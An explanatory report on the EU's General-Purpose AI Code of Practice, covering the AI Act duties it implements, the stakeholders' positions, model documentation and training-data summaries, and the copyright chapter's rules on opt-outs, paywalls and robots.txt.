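# Where AI developers and other stakeholders disagree over the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

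## What the Code is, what it rests on and who disputes it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop AI models of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Thirteen independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published the final text on 10 July 2025. The Code describes in detail how these companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Those duties are binding, but the Act states most of them in a sentence or two. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

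Much of the disagreement comes from the Act's general wording. A duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" might require only an internal memo, or it might require months of testing by outsiders. The difference matters to the company that pays for the work and to anyone who would bear the harm. The Code's drafters had to settle such questions, and arguments that the Act had left open resumed as they wrote.

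### Models, providers and the businesses that build on them

The Act's definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. It distinguishes the model from the AI system built around it. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the trained model it uses may also be part of a legal search tool or a translation service. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

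A provider is the company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The European Commission has explained that the rules bind providers wherever they are established.

A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model. The legal term also covers a company that builds on its own model, but the disputes over the Code concern businesses that depend on someone else's. For example, a firm might buy access to a large model and use it to build software that sorts job applications. The Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and gives the firm its own duties, which it can hardly meet if it knows nothing about how the model works or where it fails.

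### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the official text as of 27 July 2026, lists four main duties:

- The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it over on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) or to national authorities.
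- It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on an official template.

A 2019 EU directive allows people to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. This rights reservation is often called an opt-out. Article 53 requires a provider's copyright policy to include a way of identifying and complying with these reservations.

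A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. The provider must still produce a copyright policy and a training-content summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on those models. The effect may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, has such capabilities. Those who want the rules confined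 to a few extreme dangers can cite the definition's reference to advanced capabilities, while those who want them to cover discrimination or threats to democracy can cite its mention of fundamental rights.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk have four duties beyond those in Article 53. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

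*Article 56*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, required the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" a code covering at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. That possibility gave developers a reason to take part even if they disliked the process.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added some only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The idea of a code seems to go back to a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested legal rules for these models and suggested obligatory self-regulation instead. Under the resulting compromise, signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Adherence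 to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory, meaning a provider that has signed all or part of it, complies with the Act. Providers may rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard with stronger legal effect.

### Three chapters and twelve commitments

The Code has chapters on Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Each chapter contains one or more commitments, which are broad promises, and each commitment has measures that spell out the steps. The table follows the text in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), which reproduces the Code on an unofficial website.

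| Chapter | Commitment | Main basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1. Document the model and share the information | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) |
| Copyright | 1. Adopt and apply a copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) |
| Safety and Security | 1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework | Article 55(1) |
| | 2. Identify systemic risks | Article 55(1)(b) |
| | 3. Analyse them, including by testing the model | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) |
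| | 4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Article 55(1)(b) |
| | 5. Put safety mitigations in place | Article 55(1)(b) |
| | 6. Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access | Article 55(1)(d) |
| | 7. Send the AI Office a Model Report before release | Article 55(1) |
| | 8. Assign responsibility for systemic risks | Article 55(1) |
| | 9. Track and report serious incidents | Article 55(1)(c) |
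| | 10. Keep further records and publish summaries where necessary | Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1) |

Two of these documents recur throughout the disputes. The Framework describes how a company assesses and limits systemic risks in general. The Model Report applies the Framework to one model and explains why the company considers that model's risks acceptable. Article 55 mentions neither document; the drafters derived both from the broader duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. One of the main disputes between developers and their critics is whether this was a fair reading of the law or an addition to it.

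The table has no row for the training-content summary. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office prepared a separate template in parallel with the Code, so declining to sign the Code does not exempt a provider from the template.

Ten of the Code's twelve commitments apply only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Most developers have only the other two to follow, or just the copyright commitment if they qualify for the open-source exemption.

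### From first draft to enforcement

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the press release that accompanied the final text, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) give the later dates in this timeline:

- 14 November 2024: first draft
- 19 December 2024: second draft
- 11 March 2025: third draft
- 10 July 2025: final text, more than two months after the legal deadline
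- 2 August 2025: the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office's enforcement powers begin, for models released since August 2025
- 2 August 2027: older models must comply as well

The first draft of the Code was 36 pages long and the second was 66. The third had two commitments for all providers and sixteen for providers of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final text has ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. The drop from sixteen to ten is a poor measure of how much the drafters weakened or strengthened the Code, because the number of measures in each commitment varies.

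The AI Office chose the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on different aspects of systemic risk. The chairs of the first group wrote two chapters, while the other three groups produced one chapter together. Most of the experts came from computer science or AI governance. Only the two in charge of copyright were lawyers.

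About a thousand participants commented on the drafts, in meetings and in writing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 account of the process, lists model providers, downstream providers, industry organisations, civil society, rightsholders and academics among them. Providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, and others complained about this. The chairs did not have to reach consensus and could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, so wide participation is little evidence of agreement.

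### The parties and what they want

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, mainly want to know in advance what will count as compliance. They also want to protect trade secrets and avoid promises that go further than the Act. They differed on whether to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Some of the difference is probably because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks before the first draft appeared, so they had less to change.

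Smaller developers' first concern is the cost of compliance. A reporting duty that occupies a small part of a large company's legal department could take up much of a start-up's. The drafters partly accepted this point. The European Commission said that proportionality to a provider's size was one focus of the second draft, and the final Code allows small and medium-sized companies to put less detail in their Model Reports. Open-model developers, who publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, cannot easily monitor or withdraw a model once others have copies, so measures that assume continuing control suit them badly. But many small developers keep their models closed and some open-model developers are very large, so changes that help one group may not help the other.

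Downstream businesses want information about the models they rely on, early enough to use and in a form they can pass on to customers and regulators. They also want access to good models without delay, which gives some of them a reason to side with developers against heavier duties. A business that modifies a model can become a provider itself, but according to Zacherl's text of the Transparency chapter, the commitments then cover only the modification.

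Authors, publishers, record companies and other rightsholders mostly want developers to ask permission and pay before training on their works. Failing that, they want opt-outs that work and enough disclosure to tell whether a developer has used their material. The Code can meet only some of these demands because it cannot change copyright law, and following its copyright chapter does not amount to complying with that law. Rightsholders' positions vary with their bargaining power. A large publisher that can sell licences to developers may be content with a reliable opt-out, while an illustrator with nobody to negotiate for her may object to having to opt out at all.

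Digital-rights groups are concerned about discrimination, privacy, manipulation and AI's effects on democratic life. They want developers to examine these risks by default, and the public as well as the AI Office to see the results. They often side with rightsholders on disclosure but less so on copyright, because part of the digital-rights movement defends a broad freedom to mine text and data.

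AI safety organisations focus on the most severe harms, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control. Their main demands are testing by outsiders, risk limits that developers cannot loosen when convenient, and prompt reporting when something goes wrong. They disagree about how detailed the rules should be. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but methods for testing models are still new, so a rule that specifies today's best method may soon be outdated.

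The member states take part through the AI Board, a body of national representatives that advises the Commission. They had little influence on the text, largely because the Board's group on general-purpose models began work only after the drafting had started. Governments also have mixed motives. France, Germany and Italy, which argued for self-regulation in 2023, hope their AI industries will grow, but also answer to voters and creative industries that want protection. The European Parliament followed the drafting separately, and the co-chairs of its working group on the AI Act endorsed the final Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*.

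The US government had no vote on the EU's rules, but many of the largest providers are American, and the rules apply to them too. The Trump administration has criticised EU technology rules as a burden on American companies, and it objected to the Code while the experts were still drafting it. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others signed the Code despite those objections.

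## What providers must disclose about their models and training data

The Code's Transparency chapter requires signatories to document their models for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. Signatories decide whether to publish any of this information, and most of it never becomes public. Disagreements about the chapter are mainly over who may see the information. The AI Act separately requires every provider to publish a summary of the content it used for training. Stakeholders disagree about how much detail the summary should contain and, since August 2026, about whether companies have filled it in properly.

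### What the Transparency chapter requires

This chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has one commitment and three measures. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to document everything listed in the Model Documentation Form, a questionnaire attached to the chapter, by the time they place a model on the EU market. They may fill in the form or record the same information another way. They must update the documentation when the facts change, and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

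The chairs introduced the form in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) so that signatories could keep the required information in one place. It covers the model's name, release dates, architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training process and data, and use of computing power and energy. The recommended lengths for the written answers range from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process, and total about 3,000 words.

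Article 53(1)(a) expressly requires the technical documentation to include a model's evaluation results, but the *Model Documentation Form* has no field for them. The Transparency chapter leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to the Safety and Security chapter. For other models, a business that wants to know, for example, how often a model makes mistakes in Polish has to ask the provider.

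Measure 1.2 governs who gets the information, and the rules differ by recipient:

- **Downstream providers** should receive the items meant for them without having to ask. They can also request more, if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within 14 days, except in "exceptional circumstances", which the chapter does not define.
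- **The AI Office** receives information only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, limit it to what is strictly necessary for its work, and set the deadline.
- **National authorities** go through the AI Office. They would typically do so when checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model.
- **The public** has no right to any of it. The chapter merely encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation, in whole or in part.

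A signatory must also publish contact details so that the AI Office and downstream providers can send it requests. Measure 1.3 requires the signatory to check the quality of its records, keep them as evidence of compliance and protect them from unintended changes.

### Who sees which facts

The form has three columns of tick-boxes, one for each recipient. Some facts go to different recipients at different levels of precision. The table shows a selection.

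| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | Figure in megawatt-hours | Same figure | Nothing |
| Types of data source | Ticked categories | Same | Same |
| How the provider obtained and selected its data | Written description | Same | Nothing |
| Cleaning and filtering of data | Written description | Same | Same |
| Steps to detect bias in the data | Written description | Same | Nothing |
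| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |

The provider enters a measured or estimated figure for training energy and explains how it was obtained. A company that rents its computing power may lack the data for even an estimate, and then it enters "N/A" and states what is missing. The AI Office can request the figure, for itself or for a national authority. Downstream businesses do not receive it. A business that wanted the figure to report the climate impact of its software would struggle to obtain it under the 14-day rule, which covers only information needed to understand the model's capabilities or comply with the AI Act.

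Every recipient of the form sees which categories of training data the provider has ticked: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data (material generated by AI) and data from other sources. The form takes these categories from the template for the public summary, so this information, unlike the energy figure, also becomes public through that summary. Downstream businesses also receive a general description of how the provider cleaned and filtered the data. Only authorities receive the fuller account, about 300 words long, of how the provider obtained and selected the data. It includes how the provider acquired the rights to third-party data, unless the public summary already covers this.

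### Trade secrets, customers and the public

Margoni and King (2026), who examine how the Act reconciles transparency with trade secrets, describe Article 53 as a tiered system. Trade secrecy, the developers' main objection, has a different legal weight in each tier. A competitor that knew how a company selected its data or why it trained a model in a particular way could copy expensive work. But Article 53(1)(a), as reproduced on RGPD.com, contains no exception for trade secrets, so a provider must give the AI Office its technical documentation on request even if it contains them.

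Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law must protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. A developer can therefore object that a request is broader than the AI Office needs, but it cannot refuse solely because the information is a trade secret.

A provider's position is stronger against customers, with good reason, since a customer may also be a competitor. Article 53(1)(b), which covers downstream providers, applies "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. The clause leaves open which interest prevails when a customer needs a fact that the provider considers secret. That conflict should be rare for the items in the form. Annex XII of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the minimum for downstream providers. On data, it includes only the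 type, the provenance and the methods of preparation, and ticking "web crawling" on the form reveals little. Requests for more than the form contains are more likely to cause trouble, and the provider is the first to decide what counts as necessary.

Developers also object on security grounds. They say a public description of how a company filters its data might help someone get harmful material past the filter, which is a fair argument against publishing that field. They also say documentation held by an authority could leak. This argument is weaker, because the form does not require a company to hand over source code or model parameters, and the chapter requires recipients to put adequate cybersecurity in place.

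Writing 3,000 words of paperwork per model is a modest task for a company that can afford to train one. The law also allows some flexibility, because *Annex XI* requires documentation for authorities "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Answering customers could take more work. A start-up with a popular model might face hundreds of questions, each with a 14-day limit, and the chapter gives small firms no extra time.

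Downstream businesses have the clearest support in the law, and a recital of the chapter acknowledges their need for information, but the form leaves out something that some of them need. A firm that makes recruitment software has to worry about discrimination, yet the form marks the description of steps to detect bias in the training data for authorities only. The drafters kept to the Act's minimum, since Annex XII does not list this item. The firm can ask for the description and will probably have a good case. Marking it for downstream businesses too would have made the request unnecessary, but providers would then have had to disclose more to customers who have no use for it.

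If a provider refuses, the firm can now complain to the AI Office. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers.

Civil society groups and researchers want the information made public, but Articles 53(1)(a) and (b) require disclosure only to named recipients, which do not include the public. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, argued in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code could still add public disclosures if they contributed to the proper application of the Act. This is plausible for a voluntary text, but, as COMMUNIA conceded, such a text can include only what providers are willing to sign.

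There is still a practical case for publishing more, because nobody outside the company reads a document that the AI Office never requests. Companies have a reason to keep exact energy figures secret, since competitors could use them to estimate how much computation a company used. As a compromise, providers could publish training energy as a range without revealing much. The form already uses ranges instead of exact parameter counts for some recipients.

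### The public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, not the Code, requires the training-content summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that using the official template is mandatory. Meta and xAI have published summaries, although neither signed the Code's Transparency chapter.

The European Commission issued its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July, two weeks after the Code. The template has three sections. The first covers the provider, the model and the general character of the data, such as its languages and when collection ended. The provider also gives the amount of each type of data, but only within very broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process).

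The second section lists the sources, and the detail varies with the kind of source:

- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets used for a given type of data, such as text or images. It describes the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data:** it states only whether it has licensing deals and what types of data they cover.
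- **Other private datasets:** it names those that are already publicly known and describes the others.
- **Scraped data:** it names its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and describes their purpose, their behaviour, the collection period and the kinds of site they visited. It also lists the main internet domains.
- **User data:** it states whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services those were.
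- **Synthetic data:** it names any model on the market whose output it used for training.

In the third section the provider describes how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

The list of scraped domains is the most contested field. A provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that trained on content from two million domains would have to list 200,000 of them, while a small company with the same data would list 1,000.

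Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, has pointed out that the list covers only the most relevant domains, so even a complete answer leaves much out. A local newspaper or a photographer's website could easily fall below the cut-off even if the developer had copied all of it. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted site, but this is voluntary.

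The list also covers only what the provider, or someone acting for it, has crawled. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit compiles. It counts as a public dataset, so a developer that trained on millions of sites through it can enter just the dataset's name and a link.

### What each side wanted from the template

The Commission received more than 430 responses to a first consultation in 2024, and 111 stakeholders later commented on its preliminary approach, which already had the 10% threshold for domains. According to COMMUNIA, rightsholders and civil society organisations wanted complete lists of domains and datasets, while developers opposed naming any domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets counted as large. This is a critic's account of the developers' position, but the final template is consistent with a compromise between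 the two sides. The Commission kept the 10% threshold and set the cutoff for "large" datasets at 3%.

Some argued that the Act allowed a much longer summary. CSPLA (2024), the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, concluded that the Act did not rule out a list of the protected content used in training. The Commission replied in its notice that a list of individual works would go beyond a summary, citing Recital 107, an explanatory passage of the Act under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The Commission has the stronger argument about individual works, but the recital is a weaker objection to a full list of domains, which would be long but hardly technical.

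Open Future, a digital-policy group that had proposed its own template with Mozilla, gave the Commission's template a mixed review in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. The Commission had adopted the group's categories of data sources and its demand that the summary cover every stage of training, but asked for broad ranges instead of precise quantities. Not all developers opposed the stricter version. *EU Training Data Transparency*, from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and trains some of its own, endorsed it, and its author had contributed to the proposal.

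The AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the template for the training-data summary correctly, but will not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that a rightsholder who sues must still prove that the developer used the work and infringed their rights. It also warns that disclosure may expose developers to legal claims. This gives companies a reason besides trade secrets to disclose little, since a site's owner can use a published list that includes their domain as evidence.

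### Who has published, and how much

The duty to publish a summary of training content began to apply to new models in August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* soon criticised three signatories of the Code for releasing models without meaningful summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document about Phi-4 that resembled the template.

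They scored all five documents on 242 points. For each point, one evaluator judged the information sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second checked the result. The researchers gave more weight to the points they considered important and calculated two scores. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether readers can find, understand and act on it. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 did worst, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft had left out whole sections and answered a question about data sources with a statement that it complies with privacy law.

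*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can produce a good summary, so can rich companies. This is a convincing answer to complaints about paperwork but a weaker one to complaints about trade secrets, because developers who already publish their datasets have no such secrets to lose.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office's powers began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

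The lab's most serious finding was that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires the main domains. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the edition they had used, so readers could not tell which pages the data included. Mistral had not named its crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a given method to filter illegal content. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

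The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* keeps the running list. By the start of December, the lab had found 80 summaries and identified 46 models that seemed to lack one. It had graded 64 of the summaries for transparency, giving 46 a C or C+ and only 15 an A or B. The table shows the best-known companies, with the Swiss project for comparison.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently lacking a summary |
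|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |

A C does not prove a breach of the law, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclose more than they must. A model trained entirely on licensed data can earn a high grade with few details, because the template requires few. Outsiders also have little way to check whether the answers are true. The last column is provisional because the rules let one summary cover several models if its content would be identical for each. Google publishes one document for a family of models, but the lab objects that models in a family differ too much to share one.

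Even so, the pattern is hard to dismiss, because open or European projects fill most of the top places and the companies with the most users are mostly in the middle and lower half. Enforcement seems to have increased coverage somewhat. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

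Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much developers disclose about their models, found in December 2025 that training data remained one of the most opaque areas, particularly how companies acquire it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites that result and doubts that fuller summaries would fix the problem, arguing that a list of sources shows what a company used but not why it chose those sources or how its crawlers decide which pages to collect. The Code partly addresses this because its Model Documentation Form covers the reasons for key design choices and the methods of selecting data, but only authorities can see those answers.

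Orr also describes xAI's challenge to a California law that requires a similar summary. xAI argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI appealed.

### The AI Office's first questions

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety and security. Euractiv had already reported that many developers' training-data summaries were thin or missing. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

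Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. She did not name the developers. Under the criteria she described, a company with a poor summary may have avoided this round if it had answered the informal questions.

A company that ignores a formal request receives another and can then be fined for not replying. It can also be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a proper summary. In early December the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office's investigation of the summaries was still under way. If the Office goes on to investigate published summaries that reveal little, missing domains should be the easiest fault to prove, because the template sets a numerical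 threshold and the Office can demand the full list from the provider.

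## What the copyright chapter asks of developers

The Code's Copyright chapter expands the AI Act's one-sentence duty to have a copyright policy into five measures. *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, attributes part of the Code's two-month delay to the difficulty of satisfying both developers and the creative industries on this chapter. The chapter was also hard to draft because its measures depend on a 2019 copyright exception whose scope the EU's highest court has yet to settle.

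### The exception for text and data mining

Copyright gives authors, publishers and producers the exclusive right to allow or forbid copies of their work, even partial or temporary ones. Training a model involves many copies. A crawler downloads a page, the developer stores the text in a dataset, and the training software loads it repeatedly. Each copy needs either the rightsholder's permission or a legal exception.

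Developers rely on the exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790). For-profit companies can use it, and the directive's definition of mining covers any automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception applies only to works that the developer can lawfully access. A rightsholder can exclude a work from it by reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", for example by machine-readable means if the work is online. The developer then needs the rightsholder's authorisation, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) confirms.

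Stakeholders disagree about whether the exception covers generative AI at all. Rightsholders argue that lawmakers in 2019 were thinking of software that analyses texts, not products that compete with them. They also rely on the three-step test, a rule of EU and international law that confines exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution adopted in March, states that any exception for AI must pass this test. Developers can point to the breadth of the definition and to the AI Act, which requires them to comply with reservations under Article 4 and so suggests that Article 4 applies to training. National governments also wanted clarity. In contributions that the Council of the EU summarised, they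 raised the exception and its opt-out more often than any other topic.

The Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges that training involves copying, but that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of the exception (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Under this reading, developers may generally train on protected works unless the rightsholder has opted out, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

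This helps developers less than it seems to. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he warned that on hypothetical matters he would sometimes "express a provisional view only". The judges have yet to rule and could decide the case without mentioning training. If they adopt his reading, however, rightsholders lose their broadest argument, that developers need a licence for everything. The opt-out would then be their main protection, so it would matter even more to them which opt-outs the Code recognises.

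### How the wording changed

The table compares the December 2024 and March 2025 drafts, as COMMUNIA described them, with the final wording in Zacherl's copy of the Code.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the copyright policy | Commitment to publish | Encouragement to publish | Encouragement to publish |
| Lawful access | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | No circumvention of technical barriers | No circumvention of technical barriers, including paywalls |
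| Opt-outs in robots.txt | Commitment to comply | Commitment to comply | Commitment to comply |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts | Commitment to comply, if standardised or generally agreed |
| Information about crawlers and opt-outs | Public disclosure | "Reasonable measures", such as publication | Publication and automatic notice of changes |
| Infringing output | Best efforts against output identical or "recognisably similar" to training works | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that causes repeated infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing reproduction |

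The third draft was the least favorable to rightsholders on most of these subjects. The final text restored some of what they had lost, but not the public summary of the policy or the broad promise on lawful access.

### The copyright policy

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to describe its copyright policy in a single document, apply the policy to every general-purpose model it places on the EU market, and make named parts of its organisation responsible for the policy. The signatory does not have to publish the document.

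COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights, sided with rightsholders on this point. It argued that the opt-out system works only if creators can check and enforce their opt-outs, and that the second draft had met some of their needs without "creating an excessive burden on the model providers". Developers have the better argument from the text of the Act. Article 53 requires them to have a copyright policy, and lawmakers explicitly required publication where they wanted it, as with the training-content summary. But COMMUNIA is right about the burden, because summarising an existing document takes little work, and Measure 1.3 requires signatories to publish their crawling practices anyway, which leaves few secrets to protect.

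The European Parliament has urged signatories to adopt a public copyright policy. Its resolution does not oblige them to, so for now rightsholders can read a company's policy only if the company chooses to share it.

### Paywalls and piracy sites

Measure 1.2 covers lawful access, the exception's first condition, but only for material that a signatory crawls from the web or has someone else crawl on its behalf. The signatory promises not to circumvent effective technological protections, including paywalls and subscription barriers. It also promises not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

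The second draft's commitment to make "reasonable and proportionate" efforts to ensure lawful access was broader but vaguer than the wording that replaced it. Developers would have had to determine whether a freely available page was a legitimate copy, which a crawler cannot easily do. COMMUNIA welcomed the change because it feared the old wording would create a conflicting interpretation of lawful access in EU law. The change also helped developers, who can build a crawler that stops at a login page but could not have known in advance which efforts would count as reasonable and proportionate.

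That certainty leaves rightsholders with less protection. Suppose someone uploads a pirated novel to an ordinary blog. The blog has no paywall and no court has listed it, so a signatory can collect the novel without breaking Measure 1.2, though copyright law may still forbid it. The European Parliament holds that "lawful access" excludes pirated and infringing copies wherever they are found.

A German ruling from July 2026 supports the part of the measure that the chairs kept. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued the AI music company Suno over six compositions. The Munich regional court found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed download restrictions to scrape them from YouTube, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A developer that breaks Measure 1.2 in this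 way therefore risks losing both the exception and its standing as a signatory.

### Robots.txt and other opt-outs

Measure 1.3, on rights reservations, caused the longest argument. It first commits developers to obeying robots.txt, a plain text file in which a website's owner lists which crawlers may visit the site and which pages they may fetch. This commitment matters because a crawler can ignore the file and still download the pages.

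Robots.txt suits a newspaper that runs its own website, but it is far less useful to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites, because she doesn't control those sites' robots.txt files. COMMUNIA objected that the protocol "was never designed to opt-out from text and data mining", and asked for an equal commitment to every standardised machine-readable opt-out. The chairs replied that the Code could require compliance only with opt-outs based on an international standard. COMMUNIA found no such limit in the directive, which calls for machine-readable opt-outs, or in the AI Act, which refers back to the directive.

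COMMUNIA got part of what it asked for in the final wording. Signatories' commitment to comply with other protocols is no longer qualified by the phrase "best efforts". But a protocol qualifies only if a European or international standards body has adopted it, or if it is state-of-the-art, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in talks at EU level. Because AI providers take part in those talks, they can delay a new obligation by withholding their agreement, which makes the change a smaller concession than it appears.

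Developers have a practical case for a short list of accepted opt-out formats. A crawler that visits billions of pages can follow only the instructions it was built to read. If any statement in any form counted, a sentence in the terms of use of a Hungarian recipe site would bind a company that had no realistic way to find it. However, the Act requires developers to identify reservations of rights "including through state-of-the-art technologies", and language models can read terms of use in Hungarian, which weakens the argument. Doing so for the whole web would still cost far more than reading robots.txt.

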